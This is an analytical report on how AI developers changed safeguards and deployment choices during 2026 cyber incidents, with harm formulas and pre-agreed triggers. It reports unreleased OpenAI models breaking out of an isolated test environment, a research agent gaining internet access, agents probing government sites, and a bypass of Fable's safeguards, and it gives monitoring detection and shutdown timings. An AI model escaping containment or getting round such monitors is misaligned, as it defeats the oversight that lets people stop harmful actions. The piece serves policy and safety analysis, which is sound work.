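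The calculation does not show that the classifier was worth having for safety, because blocking help in Fable prevents little harm if an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model. The main benefit to Anthropic's users was getting the model back. At the end of August, Anthropic changed the restrictions again and let the public use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do in June.

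### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI faced a threat from its own unreleased models. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, they broke out of their isolated environment and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then examined the jobs one by one.

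In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the slowdown may be the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

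Another pause followed in the autumn, after a research agent that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access on 20 September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the timeline that OpenAI later published. The monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that, then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

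OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping such jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system fails. The speed matters because research jobs can be very large. OpenAI once ran 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 9 million in two and a half hours.

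However, the two times are not directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, whereas the two and a half hours in September included working out what had happened. If the next alert also takes 15 minutes to appear and reviewers spend an hour on it, the new system will remove only part of the delay. Stopping everything when the system fails also means that an ordinary technical fault can interrupt safe research.

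### Four reasons for a shift

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the clearest measure of how far capabilities had advanced since April. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, has stronger security than the network Mythos Preview compromised in April, and its designers did not plant a way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

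GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore indicates what an attacker might gain if the safeguards failed completely, but it is poor evidence of what a member of the public can do with the released version. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

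A rough formula shows how such a change affects the choice of configuration. Let n be the number of attempts at misuse, m the share that get past the safeguards, d the average damage from each success, and u the share of that damage that the attackers could not have caused with another model. Then

extra harm from offering the model = n × m × d × u

With 1,000 attempts a year, m = 1%, d = $100,000 and u = 50%, the extra harm is $500,000 a year. Four kinds of change affect different parts of the formula:

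| Cause | Effect on the formula | Usual effect on the best choice | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attackers | n or m rises | Tighter | A new way round Fable's safeguards |
| A more capable model | d rises | Tighter, or open only to vetted users | Mythos Preview in April, Astra in August |
| Better safeguards | m falls | Looser | The new biology classifier in August |
| Rival models with the same capability | u falls | Looser, for this developer | Weaker models matching Fable's results in June |

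The first example fits imperfectly because researchers found the bypass. Fable's safeguards were as strong on 12 June as on 9 June. The report changed the government's estimate of m. A new estimate can justify a new choice just as much as a real change in conditions can, but it calls for a different response, because more testing can show that the original estimate was right.

A more capable model also does more useful work, so the comparison has to include that benefit as well as the damage the model could do. If d rises tenfold, the developer can keep the extra harm constant by making the safeguards miss a tenth as many attempts. If it can't, it can reduce n by restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, while still letting defenders benefit.

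A tenfold fall in either m or u reduces the example's extra harm to $50,000. Better safeguards lower m by reducing the damage attackers do, while an equally capable rival lowers u even though attackers do about as much damage as before using a different product. If a developer loosens its safeguards because u has fallen, both it and the rival can truthfully report that they added little harm, even if total harm is ten times what either reports. Governments have less reason to relax when u falls because they have to care about total harm.

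The causes also differ in how long they last. A wave of attacks may end, but people rarely lose a capability once it is widely available. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. It urges governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities spread. A company that repairs its software before attackers get strong models enters the next epoch with fewer weaknesses than one that starts afterwards. Restricting a model to defenders can therefore be worthwhile even if everyone will have a similar model within a year.

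### Triggers agreed in advance

A developer can decide before a crisis what would make it change configuration. The software company might decide to switch from E to C if a batch of 2,000 tasks produces five or more serious harms. At E's normal rate of 9 per 10,000, the company would expect 1.8 harms per batch, and about 4% of batches would trigger a false alarm. If attackers raised the rate to 36 per 10,000, it would expect 7.2 harms per batch, and the first full batch after the change would trigger the switch about 84% of the time. These percentages hold only if harms occur independently and somebody notices them.

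OpenAI had a trigger of this kind for Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level. On 7 August, the company decided from preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model with tools. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, so the monitoring began more than three weeks earlier than it would have if the company had waited for confirmation.

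The company also has a rule for individual alerts. If monitoring identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. If the September alert fell under this rule, the job should have stopped about two hours earlier than it did. A written deadline makes delays visible, even if staff can still miss it.

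Written triggers cover only the threats that people foresaw when writing them. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every job that used tools. A research model that the company never planned to release was mainly responsible for the July breach. Most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

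The US government had no agreed threshold for acting on a bypass in June, and Anthropic says that developers had none either. It has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
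- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the June report would score low on at least the first criterion. A low score might have led to a quick repair while the model stayed online. But one party to the dispute proposed this scale after the event, and the first criterion matches that party's defence. Officials might reasonably give more weight to what a bypass could lead to next. It would still be useful to agree on the criteria before the next case, while neither side knows which result will suit it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but the promise sets no limit on how long confirmation may take.

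Decisions made under pressure can be too restrictive or too permissive. The June order ended up cutting off US users it did not target. In September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Developers also disagree. In August, Axios reported Anthropic's claim that its safety measures prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, but by the end of November Anthropic had paused some of its own releases.

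An undisclosed trigger is also hard for outsiders to judge. Condon reported on 26 September that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September and connected it with the agent that got online. Someone reading the news that week could not have known which event triggered the pause, or predicted whether a similar event would trigger another.

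### Switching back

Triggers usually specify when to tighten restrictions but are vague about when to relax them. In September, OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition is sensible, but outsiders have no way to test whether it has been met. A company might declare itself confident too soon because of commercial pressure, or never do so because it is nervous.

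If the software company moves from E to C when the attacks begin, it cannot tell from C's record whether they have stopped, because C causes 3 harms per 10,000 tasks in all three epochs. To find out, the company could run E again on 2,000 tasks. If the attacks were still going on, it would suffer about seven serious harms, compared with fewer than one if C did the same work. It could reduce that risk by testing E on copies of its data, or by asking other companies what they are seeing. Using D for part of the work would also provide some information, at less risk than E.

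The more work a switch directly uses up, the longer a threat has to last before responding is worthwhile. C gains about 0.2 points a month over E during the attacks. If each switch uses up a month of a perfect agent's work, as before, switching to C and back is worthwhile only if the attacks last about ten months. If the company has prepared C in advance, with tested settings and trained staff, and a switch uses up only a tenth as much work, one month is enough. Preparing an alternative can therefore be worthwhile even though the company may never use it. Anthropic had no such alternative ready in June. With a reliable nationality check already in place, it could have kept serving users in the United States who were not foreign nationals.

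Smaller changes are easier to make and to undo. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless, so in principle it can tighten one category without changing the others. OpenAI made larger changes. In August, many research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Such burdens continue after the emergency that prompted them, unless someone decides to remove the safeguard.

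Few people have a reason to make that decision, because they would get the blame for any attack that followed. To address this, the company could give an emergency safeguard an expiry date, after which its supporters have to show that it still prevents enough harm to justify its false positives. This would be dangerous for a safeguard against irreversible harm, because the deadline might pass before anyone had good evidence. In those cases, the company could require a review by the same date but keep the safeguard running until the review is finished.

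A developer can restore a filter within hours if it hosts the model, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to start with the tighter configuration when the developer expects to learn a lot soon. The reason is weaker when waiting to loosen it also does lasting damage, for example by leaving defenders without a tool while attackers build their own.
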